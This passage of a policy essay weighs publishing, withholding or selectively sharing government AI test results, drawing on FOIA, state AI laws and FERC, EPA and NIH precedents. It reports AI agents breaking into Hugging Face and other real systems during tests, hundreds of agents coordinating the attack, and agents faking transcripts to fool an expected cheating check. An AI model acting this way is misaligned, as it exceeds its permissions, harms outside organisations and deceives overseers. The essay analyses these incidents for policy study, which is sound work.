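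An alarming result shared between companies might lead a competitor to rush its own release. To avoid this, Shevlane and colleagues propose something milder than complete secrecy. A developer could report only that its model had passed a dangerous threshold, set high enough to hide the details, and share more at release. A government could adopt the same schedule, which would protect unreleased models without withholding Alder's results permanently.

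### Judging a record without seeing the others

If a record's danger depends on what an adversary can combine it with, an official needs to know about the other pieces. Lewis and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a piece of a puzzle is less hazardous when many other pieces remain unknown, and that the hardest pieces to discover are the most hazardous.

An official handling a single request probably could not apply mosaic theory. A March request to CAISI for Alder's elicitation settings may seem harmless to an official who does not know that a contractor has leaked the test questions, or that the developer will publish some transcripts in May. State offices and UK AISI may also hold related information and release it without consulting one another. Some information also becomes more dangerous over time, as when a laboratory technique gets cheaper.

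A legislature or a senior official can consider the whole set once and make a rule for everyone. Supporters add that an agency can later release a record it wrongly withheld but can never recall one it has released. Lewis and colleagues also think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it can do more harm than overestimating it.

This is the best argument for a rule over individual judgement, but whoever writes the rule can't see every piece either, and must also decide where the category ends. Lewis and colleagues deny that there are "bright lines" between dangerous biological information and the rest. They describe American rules on risky research that applied only to seven kinds of experiment with certain listed organisms. It was easy to imagine dangerous work outside those rules. A rule against releasing biology results would have the same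 problem. It might miss a test of how well Alder repairs laboratory equipment, yet it would cover a test that Alder failed completely.

Withholding can also be hard to undo, because an error can survive when few people can check it. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. Withholding the sequence limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. Other laboratories later obtained the bacterium that makes the toxin, and their findings contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The decision to withhold the sequence had therefore rested partly on a mistake that the secrecy made harder to find.

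CAISI could make a similar mistake with Alder. If the marking key contained errors, the 63% score might be far too high or too low, and nobody outside the centre could discover this without access to the file. Supporters can fairly reply that the botulinum error was discovered when the researchers shared samples with other laboratories, which does not require publication. That is a reason to pair any rule for the whole category with confidential outside checks, which a bar on release does not provide by itself.

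### Getting developers to be candid

Governments depend on developers for much of what they know about AI models. A developer that expects its internal doubts to appear in a newspaper may not write them down, or may send the government a version that its lawyers have made vague. Supporters of categorical withholding argue that a promise to consider confidentiality later does not solve this problem, because the developer has to decide how frank to be before anyone requests the record and so needs to know in advance whether it will be released.

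The U.S. Supreme Court accepted part of this reasoning in a case about payments to grocery stores through SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food. A newspaper publisher had used FOIA to request figures on how much each store received. Lower courts had ruled for the publisher under a precedent called *National Parks*, which usually required an agency to show that release would cause "substantial competitive harm" before it could treat a company's information as confidential under Exemption 4.

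The Court dropped that requirement on 24 June 2019, in a decision summarised in the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Justice Gorsuch, writing for six justices, relied mainly on the ordinary meaning of "confidential" in 1966, when Congress passed the Act. He also noted that companies may need assurances about their information before they will cooperate with federal programmes and supply what the government needs.

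Justice Breyer, joined by two others, agreed that the old test went too far but wanted to keep a weaker one. He would have allowed information to be withheld only if its release would cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests, not just embarrassment. He objected that people use FOIA to learn how officials and companies deal with each other, so the two should not be able to defeat a request just by agreeing to keep something private.

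His objection applies closely to AI testing. Alder's developer might prefer secrecy because the results are embarrassing, and CAISI might agree in order to keep its access to the developer's models. Under the majority's reading, their agreement could protect private commercial or financial information that the developer supplied, but might not protect the scores from CAISI's own tests. CAISI would also have to meet FOIA's foreseeable-harm test, so it could not guarantee the developer secrecy.

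The ruling explains why Congress might want to protect such information but doesn't measure how much more companies share when that information is protected. The recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic might have given METR less data if it couldn't redact the report, but Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen to publish long accounts of embarrassing failures.

Supporters have a strong argument against relying on compulsory reporting, because a law can force a company to file a report more easily than it can force the company to be frank. California requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A developer could meet that requirement in a paragraph. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can avoid making them and still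 disclose very little.

### State laws that already exempt a category

Three states have written confidentiality of this kind into their AI safety laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, and reports from employees who raise concerns. These records "are exempt from the California Public Records Act", so an official who receives a request for one does not have to show that releasing it would cause harm.

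New York's RAISE Act has a matching provision in *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), exempts more. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Illinois act as the third state law built on the same template and its independent audit requirement as the most notable addition.

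| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt records | Incident reports, internal-use risk assessments, employee reports | Incident reports, internal-use risk assessments | The same three as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | The office that administers the Act | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
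| Who else may see incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| First yearly report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

The rules for the internal-use assessments are tighter. In California and Illinois, only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and neither law expressly lets officials share them, though both do for incident reports. New York allows such sharing, and any report its office sends to another government body stays exempt from the state's public-records law.

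The yearly reports go to the governor and legislators. They must combine information about incidents, remove the names, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's attorney general must also produce a yearly summary of the employee reports. If only one or two incidents happen in a year, officials may have to make the summary very vague to keep it anonymous.

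None of the three laws exempts dangerous-capability results as a category. The exemption for internal-use assessments comes closest. If Alder's developer used the model internally before selling it, the summary it sent to the state might include the 63% score. The exemption matters most for a model that the developer keeps for its own use, because a developer doesn't have to publish results until it releases a model.

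California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on access to public records. To justify withholding these reports, they wrote that the reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The law withholds all of the reports because some may be dangerous to release. This argument concerns what a single report might contain, so it does not depend on mosaic theory.

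Critics can point out that many of these records describe failures and would teach an attacker nothing. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as injury or death caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights, including theft. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. A brief statement that one of these incidents happened does not explain how to repeat it.

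Supporters can reply that a report might describe a weakness the developer has not yet fixed. Details of how someone stole the weights could help another thief, and releasing them early could interfere with an investigation. But these concerns diminish once the weakness is fixed and the investigation is over, while the exemptions have no end date.

Colorado repealed a requirement to keep reports of railroad investigations confidential, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Railroad Investigative Report Confidentiality*. Regulators may now protect ongoing investigations and security information, but they can't keep final reports secret, and they must promptly release information that would protect the public. A state could apply the same rule to AI incidents and still give developers a clear promise about what stays confidential and for how long.

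The exemptions also make it harder to catch a developer or an official who hides something out of self-interest. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what will happen after an incident report in California, and that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. An expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties who report problems. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the final law covers only employees in critical safety roles, leaving out thousands of other staff and all freelancers.

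Supporters answer that officials can act on what the public cannot read. California's attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to report an incident, and officials can send incident reports to the legislature. Illinois goes further and, from 2028, requires a yearly audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, and the developer must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days. But the law guarantees state officials only the redacted report, so they may have to trust the developer's judgement about what to remove.

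## The case for publishing results

A confidential report reaches only the people officials think to send it to. If CAISI kept the Alder file private, it could still brief the developer, other agencies and perhaps some state regulators. It probably would not brief every company and university whose precautions depend on what models can do, or a statistician who might spot an error in the marking key. Supporters of publication expect the good these outsiders would do with the results to outweigh the harm attackers could do.

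### Warning defenders

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network that had separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed its internal traffic, and ran automated protection on its machines. Each model started on a connected computer, without any passwords, and had to take administrative control of the research section. Nobody told it how, and the designers had not planted a way in.

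| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Sol, OpenAI's July model, never solved it, and the company's November model always did. Sol's failures therefore help show that the ability appeared within about four months.

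UK AISI also published the conditions that made the attack easier than a real one. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' password protections, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute acknowledged the models had therefore started "from a position of assumed compromise". Without these details, readers could easily have concluded that the models can break into any well-defended company.

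The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, issued guidance alongside the results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to fix flaws in exposed systems within hours and to disconnect old systems they cannot protect, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also expects models with downloadable weights to reach this level during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If he is right, organisations have between a month and a year to prepare before attackers can run such a model without any company monitoring them.

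Haigh conceded that his advice was not new, only more urgent. A manager who has put off replacing an old server for years may need that urgency, but no one has yet measured how many organisations acted on the warning.

Even a small response could save a lot of money. If 1,000 companies respond and each cuts its chance of a $2 million breach over the next year by half a percentage point, the expected saving is $10 million. Publication would have to raise the chance of a $1 billion attack by one percentage point to cancel that benefit.

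UK AISI also released a *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, which pooled two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The best models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, a skill close to what the Alder test measures. The British government therefore published the kind of finding that a rule covering all biology results would withhold.

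These figures go out of date quickly. The institute estimated in the report that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Because both estimates were public, anyone who had planned around the first could see that they needed to change their plans.

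### Checking what developers claim

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares these claims with the public evidence.

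To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum.

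The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than at their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the extra spending may have caused the increase. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that its improvement on earlier models was uncertain.

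If models have mainly become better at exploiting flaws rather than finding them, a company with a limited security budget should repair known flaws faster. It has less reason to pay for the newest model to search for unknown flaws, since an older model may find many of the same ones.

Epoch could use only the numbers that developers and testers had released, and it read some of UK AISI's scores off published charts. Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower, another of the institute's simulated networks, in three of ten attempts, but Epoch had to leave this result out because UK AISI had not published the average number of steps completed. Publishing that average would have improved the review and given an attacker almost no help.

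### Learning from other developers' failures

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic responded by searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which it urged other AI companies to do similar reviews.

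Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, which helps explain why nobody had noticed them. Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had been relying largely on a single layer of protection, and it added others. This is unusually direct evidence for publishing results, because Anthropic named OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for its search. A private warning might have had the same effect on Anthropic, but OpenAI would have had to think of everyone else who runs such tests and warn them too.

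The first announcement was enough to start the search, while OpenAI's technical report of 26 August served to show other developers the warnings OpenAI had missed. According to the report, OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes in May on an internal service that was supposed only to supply software. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a hacking test and decided they did not need to stop the run. On 5 July they shut the service down after finding that agents had taken administrator control of it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 11 July agents were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

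OpenAI also let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigate for six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

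The investigators traced part of the problem to the benchmark, ExploitGym. An estimated 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. Anyone else using ExploitGym could act on that finding immediately.

The independent analysis has important limits. OpenAI chose the dates the analysis covered, could redact anything that was not public, and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. They warned that the model had made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. They published these limits with their findings, so readers can take them into account.

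A government tester can be just as open about its own failures. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took these actions, along with changes to the security of its tests.

### Results that find little danger

Null results are easy to overlook because they give nobody an urgent reason to act. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

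UK AISI's trends report has a more alarming result. Non-experts who used AI to write instructions for a virus experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable set, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. The two results are compatible because writing instructions is a different skill from carrying them out. Someone who knew only the second result could easily overestimate how much AI helped novices in the laboratory.

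A trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real one. Suppose that a fifth of novices could complete a task without AI. A trial with 153 people in two equal groups would have about a four in five chance of detecting an increase to 40%, but only about a three in ten chance of detecting an increase to 30%. The trial is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. It also tested models that developers have since surpassed. Publication lets other researchers repeat the trial with newer models and more people to find out when the result changes.

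A rule against publishing any biology results would have kept this finding private, but publishing only reassuring results would make any missing report look like bad news. Publishing a headline finding for every test on a fixed timetable would avoid both problems. The timetable would have to allow for delays while developers fix dangerous flaws, and the agency could announce the maximum delay in advance.

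### Informing laws and purchases

The declarations filed in Protect Democracy's lawsuit describe decisions that people had to make without federal information. The declarations mostly concern the government's rules for reviewing models, so they only indirectly support publishing test results.

The investor Tom Chavez comes closest to asking for results. *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (Chavez, 2026) describes software from his firm that sends each task to the most suitable AI model. The software depends on knowing how models perform on benchmarks, and he said that federal secrecy since June had severely hindered the work. *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026), a journalist's statement, quotes an article warning that companies would presumably learn their own models' scores "while the public will be kept in the dark".

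Two other declarations concern questions that test scores could not answer. The California legislature was considering SB 813, a bill to set up voluntary safety checks by independent organisations. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, Becker (2026), a state senator, wrote that legislators could not decide whether to match a federal framework they were not allowed to read. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026) describes how the founder of a legal software company lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June. He wanted to know whether the government might suspend a model again without notice, so that he could decide how much to spend on backups.

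Legislators could use test results for other decisions. In 2026, UK AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A legislator drafting a law that covered only closed models could use this figure to estimate how soon open models would match the ones the law covered.

Reports of failures can also influence legislation, though slowly. In October, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to look at how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents. A critic at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the government was only considering the idea and might not apply it to AI companies, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

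An insurer could use the Zero Energy results to set premiums. If it thought such models had raised a client's yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 1% to 2%, its expected claims would double from $50,000 to $100,000. The published conditions would also give it reason not to apply the same increase to a client with a round-the-clock security team, because the simulated network had none.

### The comparison with crash tests

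The US government crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings, which appear on the window sticker. Supporters of publication can point to this as a working model, in which officials test a product, publish a result that anyone can understand, and leave manufacturers to compete for better ratings.

The comparison fails in three ways. A poor crash rating does not help anyone hurt a driver, whereas a table of Alder's scores by topic could show an attacker which of its answers to trust. Car buyers also want a safer car because they will be riding in it, but much of the danger from Alder would fall on strangers, and many customers would prefer the more capable model. Finally, a car stays much the same after its test, while better tools or more computing power can make an AI model more capable.

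Safeguards are a better subject for public ratings. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the later model's protections against certain malicious requests. The time needed rose from minutes to several hours, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Developers competing for a better score would make their models harder to misuse. Attackers could still use the ratings to pick the weakest model, so an agency might have to let developers fix the worst weaknesses before it publishes the ratings.

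### Advertising, competition and training to the test

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against credulous AI hype*, argues that readers should treat developers' release documents as advertising aimed at customers and investors. A government report that a model has passed the country's hardest hacking test could be better publicity than anything the developer writes.

If governments kept their results private, the public would have to rely more on developers' own claims. Outside testers are also more likely to include unflattering results. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's model solved 39% of the company's hard challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that neither model solved any challenges at the highest level.

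Published rankings might encourage developers to rush, but they already release many benchmark scores, so a government score for a model on public sale probably adds little pressure. UK AISI partly avoided this problem in its trends report by describing overall progress without setting out to compare developers. That approach protects against a race but is less useful to someone like Chavez, who needs to know which model is better at what.

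Training to the test is harder to deal with. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned from published material about the older flaws, or the newer flaws may have been harder. Private questions, like those UK AISI uses for chemistry and biology, reduce the problem.

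Even a description of how testers mark answers can affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI's agents read the published ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that an automated marker would check their transcripts for cheating. They then worked on ways to falsify the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Testers therefore have a reason to keep some marking details from the models they test, for example by publishing them in full only after retiring the test.

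### Separating the finding from the means

An agency can decide whether to publish a detail by asking whether the people it wants to help would act differently without it. A company reading about Zero Energy needs the success rate, the cost and the conditions, but it can follow the NCSC's advice without learning how to repeat the attack. UK AISI made a similar distinction in its trends report, which includes the troubleshooting result but omits details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. For Alder, CAISI could publish the scores and withhold the questions and transcripts.

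Elicitation settings are harder to divide, but an agency can often disclose the amount of effort without revealing the exact prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. UK AISI has found that raising limits on computing power changes what a model appears able to do, so the token count is important for interpreting the result. CAISI could likewise disclose that Alder had a search tool and ten attempts per question.

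OpenAI's agents had used software flaws, and the company reported one of them to the maker on 6 July, seven weeks before its technical report described several of the agents' techniques in detail. A similar delay would not work for much of the Alder file, because no software update can make a pathogen harmless.

AI is also making it harder to publish a finding without revealing how to reproduce it. In October UK AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. As agents get better at this, public reports can safely contain less detail. CAISI could test a draft of the Alder report similarly by checking whether a current model can reconstruct what the centre has removed.

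## The case for deciding recipient by recipient

If CAISI published Alder's scores, it would still hold 150 test questions, a file of transcripts and a description of three ways past the model's filters. Posting these online could be dangerous, but a virologist could check the marking key for errors, and another developer could test whether the same three requests got past its own filters. Under recipient review, CAISI could give the virologist the questions and the developer the filter weaknesses without publishing either.

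Supporters of this approach think that publication and categorical withholding both go wrong by treating all readers alike. Most of the danger in the Alder file comes from a few possible readers, and much of the benefit from a few others. An official who can tell these groups apart doesn't have to plan for the most dangerous person who might ask. But officials can choose badly, and recipients can leak the file.

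### How a review works

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has one of the most developed American procedures. It regulates the interstate electricity grid and holds detailed records of the grid's weak points. FERC's *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) sets out the steps. If CAISI copied them for Alder, the virologist's request would go like this:

1. **Request.** She files a signed form with her name, her employer and a statement of need. The statement explains what work depends on the questions, why nothing else available would do, and how long she needs them.
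2. **Check.** An official confirms who she is and whether her need is genuine. Whoever supplied the information gets at least five business days to object.
3. **Amount.** The official weighs her need against the sensitivity of the material. She needs the questions and the marking key, but not the elicitation prompts.
4. **Conditions.** She signs a non-disclosure agreement. FERC's version limits recipients to the purpose they stated and lets them discuss the material only with other authorised recipients. They must store it securely, return or destroy it on request, and report any leak. For the most sensitive parts, CAISI could instead let her read in a supervised room without taking copies.
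5. **Logging.** CAISI records what she received and can audit how she looks after it.
6. **Appeal.** If the official refuses, she has 20 business days to appeal to the agency's general counsel, and can then go to court.

FERC also puts a weak time limit on secrecy. It protects a record for up to five years unless an official renews the protection, but the record stays private after that until an official decides to lift the protection.

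### A channel outside FOIA

CAISI could not attach these conditions to a FOIA release. Under the requester-blind rule, the virologist could post Alder's questions the same day, and anyone else could demand them too.

An agency that wants to choose who sees its records therefore needs a channel other than FOIA. Congress can exempt a type of record from FOIA and create a separate process for access. Without a new law, an agency can choose to share records with some people if an existing exemption lets it refuse everyone else. A developer or non-profit, which FOIA doesn't cover, can also hold the records itself and let outsiders apply for access.

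After the attacks of September 2001, FERC removed sensitive documents from its public files and told people to request them under FOIA. FERC (2016) explains that FOIA's exemptions would typically have covered such records, so even people with a legitimate need could have been refused. In 2003 FERC created its own channel for these people, without a special law. Congress added a specific FOIA exemption in 2015, which also overrides state public-records laws. Without that protection, someone could have asked a state regulator for documents FERC had shared with it.

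CAISI could do the same with the developer's confidential design details, which Exemption 4 probably covers. No exemption clearly fits the test questions, so CAISI would probably need a new statute to share them safely, or a non-profit that wrote and kept them.

### When sharing with a few people waives an exemption

An agency that shares an exempt record with some outsiders may lose the right to withhold it from others. Lawyers call this waiver. In *North Dakota ex rel. Olson v. Andrus* (1978), the Interior Department had given documents to the National Audubon Society, a conservation group, and then refused to give them to North Dakota. The Eighth Circuit ruled for the state. It regarded such selective disclosure as contrary to FOIA's purpose.

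The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001). The US ambassador to the United Nations had shown members of the Security Council reconnaissance photographs of Bosnia. A human rights group argued that the government could therefore no longer withhold the photographs. The court disagreed because the government had not released them to the general public.

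Sharing a record with Congress or another agency for official business does not usually waive an exemption. Sharing it with a private recipient is less likely to waive the exemption if the agency has a clear official reason, gets a binding promise of confidentiality and keeps control of the copies. An unauthorised leak does not normally waive an exemption, because the agency did not make the disclosure.

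An agency that officially publishes information waives an exemption only for what it published. To show a waiver in the D.C. Circuit, a requester has to point to an official disclosure that matches the information requested and is just as specific. CAISI could therefore publish Alder's overall score of 63% without having to release its scores on each topic.

The risk also depends on which exemption applies. Information can remain confidential under Exemption 4 when several companies hold it under non-disclosure agreements. Exemption 5 is less secure because it covers only communications within and between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply it to papers from Native American tribes that were pressing their own claims to water. A memo that CAISI exchanged with Alder's developer might fall outside the exemption for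 the same reason.

### Worst-case chemical accidents

The Clean Air Act requires companies that handle large amounts of very hazardous chemicals to estimate the effects of a worst-case release, including how far the chemical would travel and how many people live within that distance. More than 15,000 sites had to file these estimates with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA had planned to put everything online until the FBI and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could anonymously search for a target.

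EPA posted the plans without the worst-case sections, but FOIA still entitled people to an electronic copy of those sections. Congress therefore passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which exempted the worst-case data from FOIA for at least a year and required the president to make a rule for sharing it.

The rule appeared a year later in the Department of Justice and EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000). It placed paper copies in supervised reading rooms across the country. Visitors show photo identification and can take notes on up to ten sites a month, but may not copy or remove a page. They don't have to justify their interest. EPA also created an online tool that shows whether a worst-case release could reach a person's address but doesn't name the site.

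The two agencies defended this design with a mosaic argument. They conceded that some companies had already published their worst-case figures and that a skilled person could calculate others from public data. But they worried that a searchable national database would let an attacker compare sites. The monthly limit addresses that danger because one visitor would need 125 years to read about all 15,000 sites.

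The agencies allowed notes partly because compiling handwritten figures would take a lot of work. That reason is weaker now that an AI model can transcribe a photographed notebook in moments, but the monthly limit still slows anyone collecting the data.

The agencies also expected openness to prevent accidents. After EPA began publishing factories' routine toxic emissions, the factories that news reports had named as the worst polluters appeared to cut their emissions much more than others did. The agencies could not estimate how many deaths each approach would prevent or cause. They chose restrictions partly because an attacker could use the data immediately, whereas public pressure on companies would take time to work.

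Hardly anyone uses the reading rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, a later review of the system, counts 55 rooms but only 36 visits from 2022 to 2024. No state or local agency that EPA contacted for its previous review had recorded a visit. EPA expects a website called Right to Know to make most visits unnecessary. The appointment, the identity check and the journey may also put people off. With about one visit a month across all the rooms, the rooms themselves can't be creating much of the public pressure that the agencies hoped for.

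### Weak points in the power grid

FERC asks more of applicants than EPA does, but lets them keep copies. The records it moved into this system include Form 715, which contains models of how electricity flows through the grid. According to FERC's *Form No. 715 Data*, which explains how to apply for access, public access ended with an order of 11 October 2001.

FERC (2023) expected about 50 applications a year, down from an earlier estimate of 100. It budgeted for one full-time employee at $188,922, or about $3,800 per application. Grid operators handle many more requests outside FERC's system. New York's operator alone has processed 1,421 to 2,461 a year, mainly for new grid connections. These figures come from Indicated ISO/RTOs and Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026), in which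 grid operators and utilities ask FERC for stronger rules.

A well-known leak of FERC's work shows what can go wrong. In early 2013 FERC's chairman asked staff to identify the substations whose loss would do the most damage to the grid. He wanted utilities to improve their security, so FERC began sharing the results with industry that spring. Because staff worried about terrorists, they had people sign non-disclosure agreements before seeing the material.

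In early 2014, after the chairman had left, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the finding that an attack on just nine substations could cause cascading blackouts across the country, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gov't says report on power grid threats mishandled*. Press reports attributed some of the information to the former chairman. He told investigators that he had discussed only the general nature of the weaknesses with a journalist, and that the analysis drew on public sources.

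The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) found FERC's controls "severely lacking". Staff had shared the analysis for months without asking whether it was classified. Investigators also found that there was apparently no penalty for leaks by people who had left the government or never worked for it.

Many of the utility employees who could fix the weaknesses had no security clearance, which gave officials a good reason not to classify the analysis. The inspector general replied that the government could have given some of those employees clearances. The Department of Energy eventually judged the analysis unclassified, partly because its worst outcomes depended on several safety systems failing during peak demand. The leak may therefore have done less harm than staff had feared.

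FERC's agreement now warns recipients that they could face civil or criminal penalties and lose the right to appear before the commission. FERC does not require recipients to confirm that they are actually following its security rules, but the Indicated ISO/RTOs and Transmission Owners want them to do so. They make a mosaic argument, warning that advanced tools can be used to analyse accumulated leaks, but concede that overly strict rules could obstruct useful research.

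### Genetic data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used recipient review on a larger scale. Since 2007, its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) has held genetic and medical data from research participants. Anyone can read descriptions of the studies, but to get data on individuals, a senior researcher must apply jointly with an institution. A committee of government staff then checks that the project fits what the participants agreed to. Recipients promise not to identify anyone or pass the data on, and they report to NIH every year.

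Paltoo and colleagues (2014), in *Data use under the NIH GWAS data sharing policy and future directions*, counted 2,221 researchers who had obtained data from 304 studies, and 924 publications that resulted from their work. Among these precedents, this is the best evidence that a controlled system can be useful to many people, although these researchers had a stronger professional reason to apply than most people who live near a chemical plant.

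NIH also had to change its mind about which data were safe to publish. At first it published summary statistics for whole groups of participants. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could use such statistics to work out whether that person was in the group. If everyone in the group had a particular disease, the match would reveal the diagnosis. NIH put the summaries behind its application process, then reopened most of them in 2018 after reassessing the risks and benefits.

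In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress made the risk of this kind of inference a legal ground for withholding data. The health secretary may withhold research data about a person from FOIA requesters if there is even a very small risk that someone could identify the person by combining the data with other available sources. A similar law for AI evaluations could name the harmful conclusion that officials must guard against. An official would then have to show how the Alder questions help someone reach that conclusion, as the geneticists did with the summary statistics.

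### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams submitted journal papers showing how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. That December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It wanted the government to set up a way for researchers and health officials with a legitimate need to get the full text.

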